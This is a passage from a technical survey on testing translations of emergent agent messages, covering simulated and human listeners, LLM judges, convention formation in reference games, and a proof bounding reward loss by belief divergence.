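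The error can go in either direction. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for similar tasks. Agents' scores with simulated customers were too low on hard tasks and too high on moderately difficult ones. The simulations were least accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English. Researchers therefore can't correct the scores by subtracting a fixed number of points, and a correction that fits one group of users may not fit another.

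Haznitrama and Oh simulated both users in a translated conversation, with each reading only the translated messages and replying in its own language. They compared these live conversations with scripted ones, which replayed a fixed transcript through the translator. In 12 comparisons, covering two translation systems and six language pairs, the scores differed significantly in only four, and the live version scored higher in all four. They conclude that a replay recovers most of what a live simulation measures, at a fraction of the cost. Because models played the users, the comparison doesn't show how close either version comes to conversations between real people.

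Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged the conversations, and the researchers did compare its judgments with those of human annotators. They agreed on 75.4 percent of the items, but Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.40. Together, these figures imply that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 59 percent of the items.

The annotators read only the translation, while the judge could also see the original, so not every disagreement was the judge's mistake. When the researchers extended the human ratings to all their data, they found that the judge scored translations too low in three of the four languages, by up to 18.8 points. If this affected all translators equally, their ranking would stay the same, but that needs to be checked.

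Haznitrama and Oh also checked their candidate judges without human help, by rewording questions so that the correct answer changed from yes to no. Gemini's accuracy fell by 6 points, GPT-5.4's by 24 and DeepSeek V4 Pro's by 58. DeepSeek had apparently been answering yes because of how the questions were worded. A similar check for a reference game would show a model the same message several times, with the candidate pictures in a different order each time. If the model chooses by position instead of by picture, its score is weak evidence about the translation.

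### A live partner with a mute control

A live experiment avoids these substitutes, but it needs a control to show what the messages contributed. In *Human-Agent Cooperation in Games under Incomplete Information through Natural Language Communication*, Chen, Fried and Topcu (2024) recruited 150 people for a maze game. Two players take turns moving one piece towards a treasure. Each sees different walls, and only one can see the treasure. Participants played five rounds with another person, with an agent that could exchange messages, or with a mute agent.

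The researchers designed the agent's protocol instead of having the agent invent one. It had nine signals, five for moves (including staying put) and four for accepting, rejecting, asking a question and having nothing to say. GPT-3.5 translated each message from the person into one of these signals. The agent's planner used the signals to choose between equally good moves and to record which moves the person had said were blocked. The planner also proposed moves for the person, and the system turned these proposals into English sentences.

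People reached the treasure in fewer turns with the communicating agent than with the mute one in four of the five rounds. The exception was the last round, in which a long wall blocked the way to the treasure. The players had to plan several moves ahead, but each signal could convey only one. Pairs of people did much better in that round than both kinds of human-agent team. The overall difference between the two agents was significant (p < 0.05), but the test treats 630 rounds as independent although each team played five of them, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than it looks.

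Both agents used the same planner, so the advantage can't come from better navigation. The mute control shows that communication helped, but not how much of the help depended on accurate translation. In a separate test on recorded human conversations, GPT-3.5 chose the right signal 74 percent of the time. The researchers could have tested how much the errors mattered by adding a third agent that received signals from the wrong moments in the game.

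The live games also showed how many messages each player sent, which a score for single messages would not measure. The agent sent about 18 messages a round and its human partner about 9, while two people playing together sent about 7 each. An accurate translation may still be tiresome to work with if the agent sends too many messages.

### Listeners who learn over repeated rounds

People also learn during a test. Someone who sees "fence" used for a patch of land several times may come to expect it. Chattopadhyay and colleagues limited each participant to ten games because people who know an AI system better can predict its answers more accurately. The first-round score shows how well a translation works for a newcomer, and later scores show how well it works for someone who has had time to learn the translator's habits.

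The two scores can lead to different conclusions. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) had pairs of players describe ten abstract figures to each other. After every turn, the players learned whether the choice was right and swapped roles. Each figure came up once in each of five blocks. The AI player was GPT-5. The researchers kept data from 109 people.

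| Pair | Accuracy in the first block | Accuracy in the last block |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% | 93% |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% | 99% |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% | about 70% |

In the first block, GPT-5 did about equally well with a person and with another copy of itself, but by the last block the difference was almost 30 points. Pairs of people cut their descriptions from 20 words to 6, often by settling on a comparison such as "the ice skater", while pairs of GPT-5 copies kept using almost 60 words and mostly described shapes and angles.

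Jones and colleagues then told GPT-5 to write short descriptions based on comparisons, as people do. Its messages became about as long as human ones, and accuracy with human partners rose a little but stayed well below that of human pairs. Making a translator's output look more like human writing may not be enough to make it easy to learn.

In *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) had one player describe 12 baskets and the other put them in order, with the same roles for all four rounds. When GPT-5.2 described the baskets to a person, accuracy in the first round was 85 percent, slightly higher than the 80 percent for two people. It then fell by about 15 points a round, while accuracy for pairs of people rose above 90 percent.

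The main problem was probably GPT-5.2's descriptions rather than the human listeners. GPT-5.2 kept adding new wording in later rounds and sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order. In an interchange test with a fixed agent and translator, the speaker can't drift like this, so a change in the score over repeated rounds is easier to attribute to the listener.

Whether a prompted model adapts depends partly on how the researcher sets it up. Zeng, Paige and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication*, tried to explain why the two experiments had found such different behaviour between copies of a model. They ran 40 sessions of the basket game with GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5. When the prompt only asked for informative but concise messages, both models remained wordy. When it told them to shorten their descriptions from round to round,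 they used 63 and 76 percent fewer words. The prompts also differed in other ways, so the instruction to shorten descriptions may not account for the whole effect.

These models also received the pictures and transcripts from all earlier rounds, whereas the previous basket experiment did not show the old pictures again. Accuracy was high with both prompts. A model can learn from earlier rounds only if the researcher includes them in its input, so the prompt and the stored history are part of the listener, and a test report should include both.

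Practice with a simulated partner can also prepare a speaker to communicate with people. Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, trained a speaker in simulated games with repeated pictures, rewarding success and penalising long messages. According to Jones and colleagues, the speaker then formed conventions with human listeners, which untrained models had failed to do.

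A researcher can measure a model's first-round performance by clearing its input before each round. People remember earlier rounds, so testing them requires new participants, or at least phrases they have not seen before. Withholding the correct answers also slows learning. A test of later performance should use new phrases in some of the last rounds. If scores rise only for repeated phrases, the listener has memorised them, whereas a rise for new phrases too suggests that the listener has learned something more general about the translator.

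### Choosing and calibrating a listener

The choice of listener should follow from the purpose of the test.

| Listener | What it brings to a message | What it costs | Question that its score answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | Ordinary English, general knowledge and the ability to learn | Payment, recruitment and dropouts | Can people use this translation? |
| Model fitted to human data | The word meanings found in that data, including its gaps | Human data at the start, then very little | Which translator would probably suit the people in the data? |
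| Prompted language model | Broad knowledge, its own habits, and whatever the prompt and history add | Computing, and checks against people | Can this model, set up in this way, use the translation? |
| Trained neural listener | The associations it learned in training | Very little once trained | Does the translation keep information that this network can use? |

Human listeners can be inexpensive. In the 2022 study, Dessì and colleagues paid each participant $12.50, for a total of $450. That bought 2,088 answers at about 22 cents each. Telling apart two colour translators that score 0.72 and 0.86 takes about 130 rounds each, so a human test at that price would cost less than $60.

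Live games cost much more. The basket game took an hour on average and cost $12 an hour per person. Jones and colleagues lost 59 of their first 168 participants before the end, some because a partner had disconnected. Replacing people with a model saves the most in these games, but the games also give people and models the most opportunity to diverge.

To calibrate a substitute, a researcher can have it play a sample of the rounds that people also play. The sample should include every translator in the comparison, easy and hard candidates, and some scrambled messages. For each translator, the researcher should calculate how often the substitute and the human listener agree, and record which was right when they disagreed. Some rounds should go to two or more people, to show how often people agree with one another.

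The human sample can then be used to correct the substitute's score, but moderate agreement gains little. Suppose that people are right in 80 percent of rounds and that the researcher can afford 200 human rounds. Without a substitute, the standard error is √(0.16/200), or 2.8 points. Alternatively, the substitute can play thousands of rounds, and the researcher can adjust its average by the mean difference between the two listeners in the 200 shared rounds. If they disagree in a fraction *d* of those rounds and are right equally often overall, the standard error is about

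√(d / 200)

With 83 percent agreement, as in the colour game, the standard error is 2.9 points, so the thousands of extra rounds add no precision. Giving the substitute's answers less weight cuts the variance by only about a fifth. With 95 percent agreement, the standard error falls to 1.6 points, which would take 640 rounds using humans alone.

A substitute listener that agrees moderately with people can still help during development, for example by picking out translators that do no better than scrambled messages. Showing people a few of the rejected translations is still worthwhile. The CLIP retriever scored only 16 percent with the human captions, not far above guessing, while people reading the same captions scored 54 percent.

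## What task success does and does not show about meaning

Even with a well-chosen listener, the score doesn't show whether the translation was accurate. A theorem shows that if a translation gives the listener nearly the right beliefs, the team can't lose much reward. But a team can earn full reward while the listener is wrong about what the speaker saw.

### From accurate beliefs to reward

Andreas and colleagues prove a guarantee for belief matching (their Proposition 1). If the average divergence is at most *D*, a rational listener loses at most √(2D) in expected reward.

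Let δ be the largest difference between the probabilities the two listeners assign to the same event. By Pinsker's inequality, the divergence in any one situation is at least 2δ².

The theorem limits only the average divergence, so the proof also needs a limit on the average δ. Jensen's inequality supplies it, because the average of δ² is never smaller than the square of the average δ. For example, if δ is 0 in half of all situations and 0.2 in the other half, the average of δ² is 0.02, while the square of the average δ is 0.01. The average δ is therefore at most √(D/2).

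In the rest of the proof, the native listener chooses action *u* and the translation reader chooses action *u′*. Because rewards lie between 0 and 1, replacing one belief with the other changes the expected reward of any action by at most δ.

1. Exchange the native belief for the translated one. The action *u* now looks worse by at most δ.
2. Under the translated belief, *u′* looks at least as good as *u*, or the reader would have chosen *u*.
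3. Change back to the native belief, which is the accurate one. The action *u′* turns out to be worse than it looked by at most δ.

The reader therefore loses at most 2δ, which averages no more than 2√(D/2) = √(2D).

| Average divergence *D* | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.1 |
| 0.02 | 0.2 |
| 0.125 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 (no guarantee) |

A translation error lowers the listener's win rate only if it changes the listener's choice. Suppose a message should leave the listener 55 percent sure that the target is olive rather than lime, but the translation leaves the listener just under 50 percent sure. The divergence is only 0.005, but the listener now clicks on lime and wins 45 percent of the time instead of 55. That loss of 0.1 is about the largest that a divergence of this size allows. If the message should leave the listener 90 percent sure and the translation leaves the listener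 87 percent sure, the divergence is almost the same, but the listener still clicks on olive and loses nothing.

So the theorem lets us infer little about meaning from the score. A loss of *L* requires an average divergence of at least L²/2. In the colour game, the score fell from 1.00 to 0.86 when the simulated human replaced the agent's partner. If that listener met the theorem's conditions, the divergence was at least about 0.01, which is a very low minimum. A loss of zero is compatible with any divergence.

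### Where real listeners break the assumptions

The theorem covers a game with one message and one action. In the driving game, both players send messages and move at every step, and a mistake at one step changes the situation at the next, so small losses can add up. Andreas and colleagues present the theorem as a source of intuition and use experiments for games it doesn't cover.

The listener must also choose the best action given its belief. This is easy when the choice is between two patches of colour, but harder when a driver has to plan a route around a car that is out of sight. A trained agent has learned to respond well to its old partner's messages in the situations where that partner sent them. The translator may pick a vector that the partner would never have sent in the current situation, so there is little reason to expect the agent to respond well to it.

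People probably break the assumption about beliefs most often. The translator calculates what a phrase conveys from how often people use it in each state, and the theorem holds only if the reader draws the same conclusion. But people also read phrases as offers, requests and warnings. For one message in the driving game, the three best translations were "you first", "following" and "going down". A person who reads "you first" will take it as an offer and drive on. The translator chose it because people tend to say it in states like the speaker's, but a state doesn't include whether the driver means to give way.

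The proof also has a gap, because it treats two different averages as the same. The translator's criterion, *q*, averages mainly over situations in which both the vector and the phrase are likely, but the team's reward depends on every situation in which the agent sends the vector.

An invented example shows how far task success and meaning can diverge. An agent sends *m* whenever the target is the darker of two patches. Half the rounds show navy and pink, and the other half show black and teal. People say "navy" for half of the navy patches, none of the pink ones, one in a thousand black ones and nine in a thousand teal ones. If "navy" replaces *m*, a rational reader always picks the right patch in the navy and pink rounds. In the black and teal rounds, the same reader is 90 percent sure the target is teal and always picks the wrong patch.

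The team therefore loses half of the rounds in which the agent sends *m*. But those rounds hardly count towards *q*, which is about 0.005, because people rarely say "navy" when the patches are black and teal. By the formula, the loss should be no more than 0.1. Researchers who want to rely on the theorem should instead calculate *D* as the average over the situations in which the agent actually sends the message. The guarantee then holds, but here *D* is about 1.15, which is too large for the theorem to guarantee anything.

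### A false translation that earns full reward

Andreas and colleagues use a small example to show that the best translation for a task can be false. A speaker sees one of three shapes and sends a word, and the listener must pull a lever marked "large" or "small" to match the shape's size. The speaker's language has a name for each shape, but the listener's language only distinguishes shapes with few sides from shapes with many. Andreas's doctoral dissertation, *Learning from Language* (2018), gives the shapes' sizes.

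| Shape | Speaker's word | Accurate word in the listener's language | Correct lever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | square | few | large |
| Hexagon | hexagon | many | large |
| Circle | circle | many | small |

A faithful translator translates "hexagon" as "many". A misleading one translates it as "few", which makes the listener believe the shape is a square but still pull the correct lever. Which translator scores higher depends on what the listener does after reading "many", which fits one large shape and one small one. The scores below assume that all three shapes are equally common.

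| After "many", the listener pulls | Faithful translator | Misleading translator |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 2 out of 3 | 3 out of 3 |
| Either lever at random | 2 out of 3 on average | 2.5 out of 3 on average |
| Large | 2 out of 3 | 2 out of 3 |

The misleading translator never does worse, and with a listener who pulls "small" it gets a perfect score. A translator trained only on the reward would therefore tend to adopt the false word.

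A belief test, in which the listener has to name the shape, would rank the two translators in the opposite order. The faithful translator scores 2 out of 3 on average, because the listener always recognises the square and guesses between the other two shapes. The misleading translator scores only 1.5, because the listener mistakes every hexagon for a square.

A second task with the same messages would also reveal the false word. Suppose one lever is for squares and the other is for everything else. The faithful translator now scores 3 out of 3 and the misleading one 2 out of 3. The new task has to depend on a distinction that didn't matter in the old one. If it depended on size again, in different surroundings, the false word would still lead to success.

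Andreas and colleagues accept that a translator judged only by how well people and agents work together could reasonably aim for the right action. A listener who played with the misleading translator for long enough might learn that its "few" includes hexagons, but the word would still mislead a newcomer.

### Messages with nothing to translate

The speaker's own messages may also lack a meaning that a person would recognise. In *How agents see things*, Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018) examined the networks from Lazaridou and colleagues' picture game. The two agents' internal representations of the pictures matched each other almost perfectly but did not capture the conceptual properties of the objects shown. According to *The emergence of visual semantics through communication games* (2021), the agents succeeded even when the pictures were random noise. They seem to have agreed on low-level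 visual details that people have no words for.

Ben Zion, Carmeli and colleagues (2024), in *Semantics and Spatiality of Emergent Communication*, proved that a reference game does nothing in principle to prevent this. Suppose the speaker has only two messages to describe four shades of grey, with brightness 1, 2, 9 and 10. The table compares two ways of dividing the shades between the messages, with both candidates drawn independently.

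| Shades that share a message | Correct choices between two candidates | Average squared error if the listener must reproduce the shade |
|---|---|---|
| 1 with 2, and 9 with 10 | 75% | 0.25 |
| 1 with 10, and 2 with 9 | 75% | 16.25 |

Under the first arrangement, a translator could say "dark" and "light". No ordinary colour word covers the darkest and the lightest shade together, so the second has no such translation. But both earn the same score in the reference game, because the listener knows the code and fails only when the two candidates share a message. How often that happens depends on how common each message is, and not at all on what the shades that share it look like. With two candidates, the chance that the wrong one shares the target's message is

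Σ P(m)²

summed over all messages *m*. It is lowest when all messages are equally common. Ben Zion and colleagues show that any such arrangement, even one made at random, can be optimal.

A reconstruction game, in which the listener must reproduce what the speaker saw, heavily penalises the second arrangement. Ben Zion and colleagues call a protocol semantically consistent if two inputs with the same message are on average more alike than two inputs picked at random. They prove that every optimal protocol in a reconstruction game has this property if the listener can learn any response and the speaker can learn at least one consistent protocol.

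They also trained agents on both kinds of game, with pictures of coloured shapes and with handwritten digits. To compare the agents, they had them all pick a target out of 41 candidates. Agents trained on reconstruction chose the candidate closest to their copy. The last column shows how much the pictures that shared a message varied, compared with random groups of the same sizes.

| Pictures | Training game | Correct out of 41 candidates | Variation within messages, compared with random groups |
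|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes | Reference | 62% | 18% lower |
| Shapes | Reconstruction | 32% | 48% lower |
| Digits | Reference | 79% | 31% lower |
| Digits | Reconstruction | 88% | 64% lower |

For the shapes, the agents that scored almost twice as high sent much less consistent messages. Their groups were still not arbitrary, so training gave the messages more content than the theory requires. The comparison also assumes that a large distance between two pictures means a large difference in meaning, which is doubtful if the distance is measured on raw pixels.

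### Partners who succeed without agreeing

Two players can also succeed while using the same signals in opposite ways. In *Successful Misunderstandings*, Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues (2025) put two agents in separate rooms. One saw a red or green light and sent a signal, and the other opened or closed a switch. Each light had one correct action, but neither agent knew which. The sender could not see the switch and the receiver could not see the light, so they shared only the signal and the reward. The agents took turns in these roles.

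Suppose that the switch should be open for red and closed for green. The agents could settle on these habits:

| | Sends on red | Sends on green | After receiving X | After receiving Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | X | Y | Closes | Opens |
| Agent B | Y | X | Opens | Closes |

Every round succeeds. When A sees red, it sends X and B opens the switch. When B sees green, it also sends X and A closes the switch. A would therefore close the switch if it received the signal it sends for red. If A used its own response to X to predict B's, it would wrongly predict that B closes the switch for red.

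Kondylidis and colleagues ran the game 1,000 times, for 10,000 rounds each time. They then changed who could play with whom and continued for another 10,000 rounds. They measured how often the sender, given its own signal, would have taken the same action as the receiver. Rewards ran from −1 to 1, and guessing earned 0.

| Team at first | Reward | Sender would have acted alike | Change | Reward after the change |
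|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents | 1.00 | 49% | A third agent joins | 0.80 |
| Three agents, all playing each other | 0.99 | 98% | A fourth agent joins | 0.99 |
| Three agents, two of them kept apart | 0.99 | 50% | Those two may play each other | 0.71 |

The 49 percent is an average of very different runs. In about 40 percent of runs the two agents always agreed on what the signals meant, and in another 40 percent they never did. The teams that agreed recovered when a third agent joined. Those that never agreed did not, because the newcomer received X from one partner on red and from the other on green, and its response depended only on the signal. (The average reward of 0.80 means that 90 percent of rounds still succeeded.)

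A third agent prevents the problem if it is there from the start. Agent C responds to X in the same way whoever sends it, so A and B must both send X for the same light. The same holds for every other pair, so all three must use the same signal for each light. Since B responds correctly to A's signals, which are the same as its own, B must respond to each signal the way the others should respond when B sends it.

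The set-up is extreme, since there were no people and no translator, and in most reference games the players at least see the same candidates. The nearly even split between agreement and disagreement comes from a game with two lights and two actions, so it does not show how common such misunderstandings are elsewhere. Kondylidis and colleagues did find, however, that the same conditions prevented these misunderstandings in a game with three lights and three actions. This particular arrangement cannot occur in the games in the 2017 study, because both players use the same policy. They send messages in the same way and respond in the same way, so they can succeed only when their sending and responding match.

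In an interchange test with one fixed partner, even a perfect score can't show that the two players interpret the messages alike. The risk of a hidden mismatch is greatest when people learn what the messages mean from the reward, as they may over many rounds. The risk is lower when a person keeps to the ordinary meanings of English words, because other English speakers share those meanings. A researcher can check for a mismatch by giving the same translated messages to a newcomer and seeing whether the score falls.

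### Finding the cause of a low score

A low score is just as ambiguous. The translation may be bad, or the listener may be unable to use a good one. The agent may follow a strategy that no human phrase expresses. The listener may also understand the message but still coordinate poorly, for example by braking too late.

An oracle message, which correctly describes what the speaker saw, helps narrow down the cause of a low score. The researcher substitutes it for the translation and changes nothing else. If the score stays low, no translation could have fixed it. The researcher can then ask the listener what the speaker saw. If the listener answers correctly but still fails at the game, it has trouble choosing actions. If it answers wrongly, it can't use the message.

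| Cause of the low score | Task score with an oracle message | Belief test with an oracle message | Further test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad translation | High | High | The original messages do well in a new task about properties that people can name |
| No phrase for the strategy | High | High | The original messages do badly in that task |
| Listener can't use the message | Low | Low | A new partner does better with the same phrases |
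| Poor coordination of actions | Low | High | The same listener does well in a game that needs only a choice |

The new partner matters because some phrases are useful to one listener but not another, as the video captions were for people and the neural retriever. But in a game with movement, a new partner also drives or hunts differently, so the belief test gives a cleaner comparison than the task score.

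For the new task, the researcher needs a reader trained on the original messages rather than the translations. Ben Zion and colleagues did something similar with the handwritten digits. For each message, they found the most common digit among the pictures that shared it, then calculated the share of pictures that showed that digit. If the share is 60 percent, a translator that names a digit for each message can be right at most 60 percent of the time. The share was nearly 100 percent for agents trained on reconstruction and much lower for agents trained on the ordinary reference game. A low share doesn't prove that the messages are untranslatable, since they might describe the slant or thickness of the pen strokes instead.

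An oracle message can also set too high a standard for the translator, because it describes everything the speaker saw, while the agent's own message may have conveyed much less. A fairer version gives the listener only the belief that the original message supports, written as percentages, such as "olive 90, lime 10" (invented figures). The researcher can then measure what the team loses at each step between the agent's partner and the person.

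| Listener and message | Score | Loss at this step | Probable cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's partner, original vector | 0.95 | | |
| Person, belief written as percentages | 0.93 | 0.02 | The listener |
| Person, best phrase on the translator's list | 0.83 | 0.10 | No phrase on the list fits |
| Person, phrase that the translator chose | 0.65 | 0.18 | The translator chose badly |

In this example, a better way of choosing phrases could recover up to 18 points, and a longer list might recover up to 10 more. To find the best phrase for each vector, the researcher has to try several with listeners. The researcher should use one set of rounds to choose the phrase and another to score it, because a phrase may win the first set partly by luck.

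These tests could add a lot to the driving game results. The agent recovered only about a third of the reward gap when it received people's translated words. The belief test suggests that the agent often misjudged the speaker's state, but the replayed driver also could not respond to the agent. The published scores don't separate these two problems.

Andreas and colleagues could have used an oracle suited to the agent to test whether the shortfall came from the replay or from people's words and their translation. They could have run a second agent in the recorded driver's situations, much as they did in labelled states to build the direct translator, and passed its vectors to the first agent in place of the translated words. A reward close to the agent pair's 1.93 would have meant that the agent could cope with a recorded partner and that the words or their translation caused the shortfall.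 A reward that stayed near the 1.54 earned with translated words would have pointed to the replay.
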